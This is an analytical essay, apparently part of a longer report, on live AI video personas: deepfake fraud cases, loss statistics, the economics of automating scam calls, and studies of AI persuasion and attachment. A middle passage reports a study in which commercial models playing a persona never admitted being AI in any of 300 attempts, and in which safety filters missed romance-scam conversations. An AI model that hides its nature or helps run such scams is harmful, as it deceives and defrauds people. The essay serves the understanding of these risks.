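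The best-known case involves Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he suspected phishing but dropped his doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) puts at $25.6 million.

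According to police, everyone on the call except the employee was fake. The fraudsters had copied the executives from public video and audio on YouTube. The videos were pre-recorded and included no dialogue or interaction with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), so neither a human operator nor an AI was responding to the employee live.

The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a similar scam targeting the finance director of a multinational in March 2025. Someone posing as the chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp, and a supposed lawyer had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. He then joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive and others, and sent more than US$499,000 the next day. He became suspicious only when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. His bank alerted the police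 quickly enough for officers in Singapore and Hong Kong to freeze the money. It is unclear whether the faces on the call were recordings or were controlled live by an operator.

The fake Wong meeting of May 2026 was far more elaborate. Someone posing as Singapore's Secretary to the Cabinet invited a businessman to a briefing on the Strait of Hormuz. The call appeared to include the country's president, the Canadian foreign minister and staff of the investment firm BlackRock. Fintech News Singapore reports that the victim also received a forged letter, with the prime minister's signature, promising to repay any funding within 15 business days. He transferred at least S$4.9 million, believing he was giving the government urgent help, according to the news site Mothership (2026).

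In his closing remarks, the fake Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance. To do this, the fraudsters only needed to know in advance who was coming, but the victim may have taken it as proof that the exchange was live. The Singapore Police Force found that the speakers' lips did not match the speech, that all the sound came through one account, and that some backgrounds were distorted. It concluded that the videos were pre-recorded, with false speech laid over them, so as in the previous case, nobody was controlling the faces live.

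In both Singapore cases, the video meeting gave the scam authority, while people, including a supposed lawyer, did much of the persuading off camera. A live AI persona could do both, and could answer questions, which a recording can't do. Each persona could also join from its own account with its lips and speech in sync, so two of the signs the police noticed would probably disappear.

### People behind borrowed faces

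Where the target expects a conversation, fraudsters have mostly used human operators, as in the Baotou case of 2023.

Fortune (2025) describes a job applicant who repeatedly refused to turn on a camera, saying it was broken. When the recruiter, Liporazzi, suggested rescheduling, the applicant offered to restart the computer and eventually appeared on screen. The edges of the face were distorted, and the eyes and mouth did not move in time with the words. The applicant was probably a person using a face swap, and there is no known loss. Liporazzi now requires video in interviews, which is sensible but would not stop someone with better software.

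The FBI (2026) lists similar signs in its annual report on internet crime, including coughs and sneezes that do not match the video. Victims reported losing almost $13 million in 2025 to employment fraud that involved AI. The FBI thinks the fake applicants are generally not after money and seem to want access to company networks. It also identified dozens of companies affected by a North Korean scheme that places IT workers abroad under false pretences to raise money for weapons. Those workers are real people who can work without a deepfake, and the FBI does not say how many used one.

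The most systematic use of face swaps is in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold trafficked workers and force them to defraud people online. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The compounds specialise in "romance-baiting", in which a worker befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Victims sometimes ask to see the person they have been writing to. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 described the use of synthetic media, including brief "verification" calls with a face swap.

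Some scam compounds now hire specialists for these video calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which draws on a WIRED investigation, mentions advertisements for jobs with about a hundred live video calls a day. A caller working a 12-hour shift without a break would have about seven minutes for each call. The job seems to be to convince targets that the face is real and then hand them back to the people who write the messages.

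*Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a fraud ring that took more than $46 million before Hong Kong police broke it up in October 2024. Victims first received a text from a stranger and later saw her on video calls with an AI-made face. The most likely explanation is that a hired caller used a face swap.

There is now a market for face-swap software. Haotian, a Chinese-language app, works with WhatsApp, WeChat and Telegram and offers about 50 facial settings. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found at least $3.9 million in payments to Haotian, almost half with ties to a scam marketplace under US sanctions, according to Briefly's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams*. Many such tools used to fail when the user touched their face, but Chongluadao, a Vietnamese anti-scam group, reports that Haotian's mask stays in place, so asking the other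 person to do this is no longer a reliable check.

None of these cases is known to have involved a live AI persona. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because victims rarely learn what software the impersonator used.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 4% of all internet crime losses reported to the FBI that year, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts at $20.877 billion.

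| Type of fraud | Losses with AI mentioned, $ million | All losses, $ million | Share with AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 632.0 | 8,648.6 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 30.3 | 3,046.6 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 19.5 | 2,134.7 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 19.0 | 929.3 | 2.0% |
| Employment | 12.6 | 362.9 | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 7.1 | 797.9 | 0.9% |

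In business email compromise, fraudsters pose as a boss or supplier to divert a company's payment. The FBI reports more than $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

These figures don't separate text, cloned voices, recorded video and live calls. A complaint about an email polished with a chatbot can get the same label as one about a faked video meeting. The label also depends on the victim noticing AI and mentioning it. The FBI says that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved, so the true share is probably higher. Some complaints may also be wrongly included, since a victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the fraudsters used none.

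The average loss was about $224,000 in the 135 business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI, compared with about $123,000 across all complaints in that category. AI may help fraudsters take more from each company, but a company that loses more will also investigate harder and is more likely to discover that AI was involved.

Other official totals are larger but even less specific to video. The US Department of Justice puts reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud at $3.96 billion in 2023, $5.8 billion in 2024 and more than $7.2 billion in 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) cites a government estimate that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024. The people running such scams do most of their work by text chat.

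Police in Singapore recorded 3,363 cases of government impersonation in 2025, up from 1,504 the year before, with losses of about S$242.9 million. VegOut's *Inside the deepfake Zoom “boardroom” that cost a Singapore businessman S$4.9 million*, which quotes these figures, notes that the country's total scam losses fell in the same year. The case count does not show how many victims saw a fake face.

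So nobody can say from these statistics how much money people lose to fraud on live video, let alone to live AI personas.

### What changes when no operator is needed

Radia and Radia advertise live video characters at $0.06 a minute. At that price, a 20-minute call would cost roughly $1.20, and a thousand would cost roughly $1,200. The language model may cost extra, so the second row below assumes that everything besides the video doubles the total.

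A thousand 20-minute calls take 333 hours. The rows for people use 667 paid hours, on the assumption that people spend half their paid time on calls. The hourly costs are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, not reported wages.

| Who holds the calls | Assumed cost per hour | Cost of 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI persona, video only | $3.60 of talk | $1,200 |
| Live AI persona, everything included | $7.20 of talk | $2,400 |
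| Coerced worker, upkeep only | $1 of working time | $667 |
| Low-wage hired caller | $5 of working time | $3,333 |
| Hired caller in a rich country | $20 of working time | $13,333 |

On these assumptions, software that costs $2,400 for a thousand calls is cheaper than a worker who costs more than $3.60 an hour, so it undercuts ordinary wages but not forced labour. Insiders likewise told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than commercial language model services. Those interviews ended in 2025, and falling prices could make software cheaper than forced labour too. A fraudster might also avoid the video fee by running a free avatar model, such as AVTR-1, on their own graphics card. Commercial providers can close a suspicious customer's account, but a model can't be withdrawn from someone who has already downloaded it.

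Cheaper calls could also make poorer people profitable targets. If one call in a thousand succeeds, a fraudster paying $13.33 a call must take about $13,300 from each victim to break even, compared with $2,400 at $2.40 a call. Compounds currently drop people who have little money because building trust takes weeks of a worker's time, and automation would weaken that reason. For groups that use forced labour, though, the calls in this example are already cheap enough that automation would change little.

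The number of calls a group can hold at once would no longer depend on its staff, and this probably matters more than cost. A thousand calls could take place in the same 20 minutes, before a bank could warn anyone. A fast response can recover the money, as it did in the March 2025 case, when the police acted within days of the transfer.

Human operators are also limited by the languages they speak, though they can already get round this in text. Gressel and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined two sets of AI tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, one of them a translation product. But a face swap doesn't translate speech, so a spoken call can expose an operator who has sent fluent Portuguese messages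 for weeks. A live persona with a good multilingual speech model could keep up the pretence, though quality will vary by language.

Software also doesn't work shifts, so it can call someone every evening for months at the same price per minute. Unlike a worker held in a compound, it can't escape and talk to the police, or feel sorry for the target. Gressel and colleagues think that raids on compounds will push the gangs towards automation, because a group without a large building full of captives is harder to find.

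The gangs would still need people for other work. In one compound division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff looked for targets and built trust, while the other 13% handled management, technology, money laundering and the final stage, when victims send large sums. Insiders consistently said senior specialists handled this last stage because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Fraudsters also need bank accounts to receive the money, and the police recovered funds through such accounts in Singapore and Hong Kong. Live personas could replace much of the 87%, but the gangs would still need the senior specialists and the bank accounts.

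### Can a language model win a target's trust?

Gressel and colleagues tested this in text. They told participants they would get to know two people over WhatsApp for seven days, as part of a study of online relationships. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was a system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both used invented life stories, followed a week-long plan drawn from real scam playbooks, and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

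The twenty-two people who finished the week trusted the model more than the human on a combined score from three questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). They also sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener, and another found its company almost addictive.

The model persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46%) to install its app, and the human persuaded four (18%). Every participant interacted with both, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, then six people complied only with the model and none only with the human, which gives an exact two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. The *p*-value rises to 0.07 if only three people complied with both and to 0.18 if nobody did, so the result for compliance is less firm than the result for trust.

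The comparison may also have favoured the model. The human partners took part as part of their regular work, without the months of practice that compound workers get or the threats that keep them working. The model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and the two apps may not have been equally appealing. Participants also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial did not test whether a model could keep the attention of someone free to ignore it. Real scams last longer and ask for money. Still, the model did strikingly well given that the participants were mostly educated people with ties to a university.

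Some participants had briefly suspected the model during the week but accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from random guessing. They had evidently noticed real differences without drawing the right conclusion at the time. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, because people reinterpret earlier oddities once they know one partner was an AI. The result may also show that a warning helps.

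The safeguards in commercial models did little to prevent the deception. The researchers gave the same persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. No model identified itself as an AI in any of the 300 attempts. The companies have since replaced those models, and current ones may behave differently.

Filters that scan messages for harmful content also failed to detect romance scams. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three widely used filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, but on inspection every flag was for something innocent, such as friendly teasing. The messages look like ordinary friendship until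 someone mentions money, and a human may take over from the AI before then.

These results do not transfer directly to video. The text system could hide its processing time in delays of several minutes, which people expect when texting. A live persona has to answer within a couple of seconds while keeping its face, voice and story consistent. Seeing a face might make the target trust the persona more, or a small visual fault might end the relationship. No published trial appears to compare a live AI persona with a human operator at winning trust.

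### Does fraud need video?

Fraudsters already steal large sums without AI that can pass as human in live video. In April 2026, the chief executive of a company in Singapore answered a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of its headquarters, and the company then transferred US$36.3 million for a supposed acquisition. The fraud cost more than the Arup case, and Fintech News Singapore mentions no deepfake video. In the same month, a commodity trading firm sent US$6.6 million to a false account because of an email address with two letters swapped, though it later recovered the money. TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* reports that a Hong Kong man lost about $1.27 million to AI voice notes that imitated his father.

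The FBI figures support the same conclusion. Only 1% of losses to business email compromise were in reports that made any mention of AI. Even if victims fail to notice AI nine times out of ten, most of that money would still have gone to fraudsters who didn't use it. Anyone who expects live personas to multiply fraud losses has to explain what they add to methods that already work. That question is also central to the argument over marginal risk.

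Video seems to help scammers most when the target has doubts. The Arup employee was suspicious of the message until the video meeting convinced him. In the compounds, workers build trust by text and use the face swap for a short call when a target wants to see them. Criminals pay for software and hired callers to do this, and they would presumably stop if it did not help. Radia and Radia claim that video calls "close more deals" than text or voice, but they sell video calls and offer no figures.

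None of this evidence measures how much seeing a face affects whether people comply. The Arup employee might have paid after a telephone call, and the fact that criminals spend money on video shows only that they think it is worthwhile. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive the same harmless request by text, voice or live video, and count how many in each group agreed.

If video matters mainly to people who doubt the scammer, live AI personas may add little to fraud against people who would have paid anyway. The new victims would be careful people who now protect themselves by insisting on a video call. Gangs can already fool some of them with a face swap, but a human operator has to make each call, which limits how many people they can reach.

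## Harms that arise without a fraudster: attachment, persuasion and lost trust

Some critics think machines that pass as people do harm even when nobody steals anything. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors were early critics. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line" and wanted the field to understand its effects well enough to block foreseeable harm. In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and called for a ban on such machines.

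### Dennett's case against "counterfeit people"

Dennett's essay in *The Atlantic* compares fake people with fake money. Societies punish counterfeiters severely because fake money undermines trust, and Dennett thought fake people would do more damage. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He may have had a personal reason to worry, since the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had trained a chatbot on his writings, and its answers sometimes fooled experts on his work.

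The essay is short and makes many claims at once. A critical reply, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. People tend to trust anything that behaves like a person.
2. Once counterfeit people are common, nobody can assume that a stranger is real, and eventually checking may not help.
3. Powerful companies and governments control the technology and can use this misplaced trust to manipulate people.
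4. People who can't keep up will stop paying attention and become passive.
5. Democracy depends on citizens who are informed and active enough to consent to how others govern them.
6. The law should forbid anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom, and severely punish whoever creates the risk.

Dennett concludes that the law should ban counterfeit people and punish their makers.

Premise 1 draws on what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting how something will behave by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Some critics call him inconsistent because he also held that if this works well enough for a system, the system really does have beliefs. A good enough counterfeit person would then seem to be a real one. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that there may be more to being a person than having beliefs, and that many persuasive agents under one company's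 control would be dangerous even if each had a mind.

Premise 3 is less true than it was in 2023, because free talking-face and voice models let more people manipulate others. These models also make a ban harder to enforce.

Dennett gives no evidence for premise 4, which is the weakest. People who stop trusting strangers online might rely more on people they already know.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Schliesser might object to premise 5 on the grounds that democracy needs only the consent of the governed, informed or not. People have long complained about ignorant voters, and democracies have survived. But this objection defeats only the prediction that democracy will collapse, because deliberately deceiving voters is worse than leaving them uninformed.

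Philosophical Disquisitions also suggests that educated people fear the technology partly because it erodes their own advantages, though it accepts that this wouldn't make their other fears wrong. More importantly, it questions whether the threat to freedom comes from AI that resembles a person or from AI in general. Experiments on persuasion can partly answer this question.

### Seth's version, applied to Griffin

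Anil Seth took up Dennett's argument in Nautilus, six days after Tavus announced Griffin. His version has four premises:

1. People on a live video call cannot tell Griffin from a real person.
2. Systems like this will enable scams, exploit lonely people and worsen mental illness.
3. When people can't tell whether there is a mind behind the words, they find it hard to trust anything and may withdraw altogether.
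4. No legitimate situation justifies an avatar that people can't distinguish from a person.

Seth concludes that nobody should be allowed to create fake people and send them out into the world.

Premise 1 overstates Tavus' result, but the argument doesn't really depend on the overstatement. Fooling about half of unsuspecting callers would be enough to cause most of the harms Seth fears.

The essay offers little evidence for premises 2 and 3, which are predictions. Premise 4 matters most for a ban, because if some uses do need an avatar to be indistinguishable from a human, Seth has to weigh their benefits against the harms.

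### Attachment to AI companions

The best trial of attachment so far is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They used a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, and varied its strength from −1 to +1. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed life experiences and gradually revealed more about themselves.

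In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew from week to week while their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found no benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

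These effects are real but modest. Sadness grew for users of every version, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. It grew more with warmer versions, but that difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045). The lack of a measured benefit also doesn't show harm. Still, a small average effect could hide serious dependence in a few people, and companies already sell this kind of product to very large numbers of users. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

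People became most attached to moderately warm versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on their scale, so ordinary chatbots are already on the warm side.

The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so telling people would not have prevented any of this.

### Would a face make attachment stronger?

There seems to be no comparable trial of a live AI persona. Tavus already sells AI companions, called PALs, that it describes as "always present". Runway, another avatar company, warns in *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly* that people instinctively trust faces, and that an always attentive avatar could replace human contact for lonely users.

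The evidence doesn't clearly show that a face increases trust. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that the lack of a face makes people less afraid of judgement and more willing to share personal information. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants' average trust rating was 7.5 out of 10 for a voice-only agent and 7.05 for a virtual human. Individual ratings varied by about 1.5 points or more, so the difference may be due to chance. A more convincing face might also earn more trust than the one in that study.

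A chatbot's voice may affect users mainly at the start. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which voice chatbots reduced loneliness more than text chatbots did, but the advantage shrank with prolonged use. The effect of a face might fade in the same way, and a short trial would then overstate both the comfort and the risk.

### Minors and the bereaved

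Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions, and mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The lawsuits show how serious the concern is but can't establish how often companions cause harm. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues included only adults. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers give teenagers a companion designed to increase attachment, so evidence about minors will probably have to come from surveys and company records.

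Seth is particularly worried about "deadbots", which imitate people who have died. At a conference in 2018, he watched an AI company propose a way for German schoolchildren to keep questioning Holocaust survivors. Software would match the children's questions to clips from recorded interviews, and would generate an answer if none had been recorded. The company then discussed avatars of dead parents and even dead children. Seth thinks an avatar of a dead daughter would probably stop her parents from grieving properly. He also cites estimates that the market for a "digital afterlife" will reach about $80 billion within a few years.

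He cites no trial of this, and some people might find such an avatar comforting for a while. Disclosure is of limited use here because the parents already know that their daughter is dead. They could still be misled about whether she would have said what the avatar says. Marking which answers come from recordings and which the software invented would help with that, though it wouldn't make the avatar easier to give up.

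### Text persuades without a face

AI is already very persuasive in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), almost 7,000 people had conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who could prepare in advance and earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

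The same pattern appeared with real money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers had to type, which may have put them at a disadvantage because they normally work by talking.

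The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Participants found the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. The slower pace probably caused both changes, so a human manner might still make an AI more persuasive if everything else stayed the same.

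This matters for live video because people speak much more slowly than a language model writes. A persona speaking at 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute call, the typical length of conversations in the first text experiment, would say about 1,050 words. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted one about 350. A live persona would therefore lose some of text's main advantage, and its face and voice would have to compensate.

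### What a face and voice add

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability for at least five minutes with one of four avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars depicted an unnamed woman, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and a beluga whale. Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs, and each pair included a low-packaging option.

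People who spoke with the unnamed woman chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products, out of four, than those who used the text chatbot. Their environmental attitudes did not improve significantly more than the chatbot users' did. None of the conversations made participants more willing to donate or share climate information than having no conversation.

The avatars looked animated, and the whale influenced product choice about as much as the human figures did, so the effect didn't depend on passing as human. About two months later, among the half of participants who returned, only the whale group was still clearly ahead of the group that had no conversation. Some participants had another session in between, so this wasn't purely the effect of one call.

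The avatars in this experiment added a face and a voice together, so the voice alone may have produced the effect. The text chatbot was also a weak comparison. It was instructed to give most figures only on request, so it lacked the large number of factual claims that made text so persuasive in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Albrecht and colleagues did compare voice with face. They split 92 people into four groups for a seven-minute conversation. Three groups talked with a simulated older version of themselves, presented as text, voice or a photorealistic avatar, and the fourth talked with a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions of the future self made participants feel more connected to their own future, with no significant difference between formats. But with about 23 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.8 standard deviations,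 so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage for the face.

Studies of voice alone also don't isolate what voice adds to persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI could persuade people in spoken conversation, but only 24 people took part by audio, and they could read a transcript as they talked. In a larger experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people discussed feminism aloud with an AI. The AI flattered and accommodated almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds. Even the version that wasn't told to take a side moved opinions in a pro-feminist direction.

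Changes in attitude may not predict changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Tests of a live persona should therefore measure what people do as well as what they say they believe.

So a talking avatar may influence some choices more than text does, but there is no good evidence that it has to look human to do so. This supports the suspicion that Dennett blamed the wrong feature, at least for persuasion.

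### Persuasion that lasts

Some of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI can last for months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

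Because the effects fade that much, long-term influence probably depends on repeated contact, which a companion provides. Flattery might add to that influence by keeping people coming back, even if it doesn't change minds directly. Nobody seems to have tested a lifelike companion that argues for something over several months.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could concentrate power, either among those who can afford the best systems or among the companies that decide which views their models will argue for. They also note that it could help small charities compete with richer rivals. Participants in their experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (*r* = 0.05). That supports Dennett's worry about informed consent, although the experiments used text. Labelling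 messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

### Doubting real people

Dennett's second premise is about people who may never meet a counterfeit person. If a stranger on a call might be a machine, people will suspect human strangers too.

Real people could bear most of the suspicion if callers began to doubt that strangers on video were human. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 strangers on video calls are undisclosed personas, that callers mistake personas for humans 48% of the time, and that they wrongly suspect 10% of real people. They would then suspect about 5 personas and 99 real people, so about 95% of those suspected would be real. If 100 of the 1,000 were personas, about 63% of those suspected would still be real.

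The 10% is an assumption, and most people on an ordinary call suspect nobody. Warnings could make people more suspicious. In the text experiment with GPT-4, judges who knew they might be talking to a machine mistook about a third of the real people for machines. On video calls, people would probably be most suspicious of those with a poor connection, a stammer or limited facial movement.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, though, now that a video call is weaker proof of who someone is. People then have to replace an easy check with a slower one. Seth's further prediction, that people will withdraw from online life, is much more speculative. He points to the growing number of AI-generated posts on social media, which gives people more to doubt but isn't evidence of how they will respond.

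### Recordings in court

A person caught on a genuine recording can also claim that it is fake. Legal scholars call this the "liar's dividend", because the liar benefits from other people's forgeries. The claim can work if jurors know that forged videos exist, even when nobody has forged one in that case.

American courts are debating what to do about both problems. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. A witness who recognises the voice can be enough to meet this low standard. Cloned voices make such testimony less reliable, because an honest witness could mistake a clone for the real voice.

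One proposal is a new Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fakes. In an earlier draft, the party challenging a recording would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The first step would help limit the liar's dividend, because saying "deepfake" would not be enough to keep out a genuine recording. But that step could also be hard on an honest person who can't afford an expert to examine a forgery.

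IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have both warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for the courts. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 (1.6%) had so far faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. That is a reason not to rush a new rule, although the survey doesn't count fakes that nobody noticed or show how many of the claims were dishonest.

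### Which harms need deception?

Telling someone that they are talking to an AI helps only with harms that depend on their not knowing.

| Harm | Must the person be deceived? | What changes if they know |
|---|---|---|
| Confiding in a supposed human stranger | Yes | They can decide whether to continue |
| Believing a persona's invented life experience | Yes | Its story stops counting as testimony |
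| Growing attached to a companion | No | Probably little |
| Becoming stuck in grief with an avatar of the dead | No | Little, though labels could mark invented answers |
| Changing one's mind after hearing many claims | No | Apparently little |
| Suspecting real people | No | Little, unless nearly all personas carry labels |
| Dismissing true recordings | No | Little |

The first two rows also involve a wrong that surveys would miss. Someone who spends an evening comforting a stranger has reason to resent learning that the stranger was an AI, even if they enjoyed the conversation and lost nothing by it.

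The last two rows concern people who may never have spoken to a persona. Even if honest companies label their products, an unlabelled caller might still be an AI from a dishonest one. Labels would reassure people about strangers only if they were so common on AI callers that a caller without one was probably human.

### The case for lifelike personas

Tavus' chief executive, Hassaan Raza, argues on the Griffin page that people currently make most of the effort when they talk to machines. They simplify what they say, avoid pausing in case the software interrupts, and wonder whether it heard them. He thinks people evolved to communicate face to face, so a machine that reads and produces the signals people use in person would let them concentrate on what they want to say.

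This is a good argument for better timing and expression but a weaker one for looking human, because a cartoon character could also nod, wait and look thoughtful.

Tavus' *Our commitment to ethical AI* lists uses such as tutoring, language practice, mock job interviews with a scorecard, and attention for older people whose relatives can't be there. It also says there have been no serious cases of the technology replacing people. Outsiders would find this difficult to check, and a company can't easily know whether a persona's visit replaces a visit from a daughter.

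Realism seems most useful for rehearsing hard conversations. A nurse practising how to give bad news, or a manager practising a dismissal, needs a partner who hesitates, gets upset and reacts to clumsy wording. A text chatbot can't train someone to notice facial expressions. Trainees can know throughout that their partner is an AI.

Live personas could also help people who struggle to read or type. Most of that benefit comes from speech, but a visible face can show whose turn it is to talk, and accurate lip movements might help someone with poor hearing. But when participants watched a video of a medical avatar in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to their trust, perhaps because the sound wasn't always clear. The avatar's hospital uniform contributed least.

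Some evidence suggests that characters can help people learn. Albrecht and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an interactive Leonardo da Vinci improved learning and motivation more than text alone. The learners knew he wasn't really Leonardo. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* claims that letting AI appear human has no benefit at all, which goes too far given the rehearsal cases. Seth himself accepts that some humanlike behaviour may help.

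### Does any legitimate use require being indistinguishable?

Seth can't think of any legitimate situation that justifies people being unable to tell an avatar from a person. He isn't rejecting all humanlike AI. Tutoring, language practice and rehearsal don't refute his claim, because the user can know what they are talking to, but two other cases are harder to reconcile with it.

The first is a fraud drill. A bank tells its finance staff that they may get a video call from a fake executive in the next three months, and the staff agree to take part. If the persona has an obvious fault, staff will learn to look for that fault instead of calling the executive back on a known number. The exercise works best when staff can't tell during the call that the executive is fake, and the bank explains everything afterwards.

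Criminals already use face swaps, and banning new personas wouldn't remove the software people have downloaded. The bank would therefore still need this drill if companies stopped building such systems, though Seth could argue otherwise. A human actor with a face swap could also run the drill, but it would cost more and be less consistent. That option weakens the case for using an AI but doesn't make the exercise illegitimate.

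The other is a blinded experiment. To find out whether an AI persuades or comforts people better than a human does, researchers need to keep participants' expectations the same in both groups, because participants' opinion of AI can distort the result if they know which partner is the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues used a single-blind design with people who had agreed to take part. A similar study on live video would need a persona that participants couldn't easily identify as an AI, and it could test Seth's own predictions. Participants can agree in advance to talk with either a person or an AI without learning which. Tavus' study gave its participants less choice because it told them to expect another participant.

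So premise 4 is false as Seth states it, but the exceptions are narrow. In both cases, people agree beforehand to some uncertainty, someone responsible supervises the calls, and participants learn the truth soon afterwards. A bank or laboratory could run these calls with restricted access to the system. The exceptions don't justify selling a persona that ordinary callers can't recognize as AI and that nobody has to disclose to them, which is Seth's main worry.

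## Consent: whose face is used, and who is being spoken to

A call with a live AI persona can wrong both the person whose face or voice the software copies and the person on the call. A company can treat one of them fairly and still wrong the other. For example, an actor might license her face to a lender whose customers then believe they are talking to her. Or a persona might introduce itself as an AI but use a man's face without his consent.

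### What each person would have to agree to

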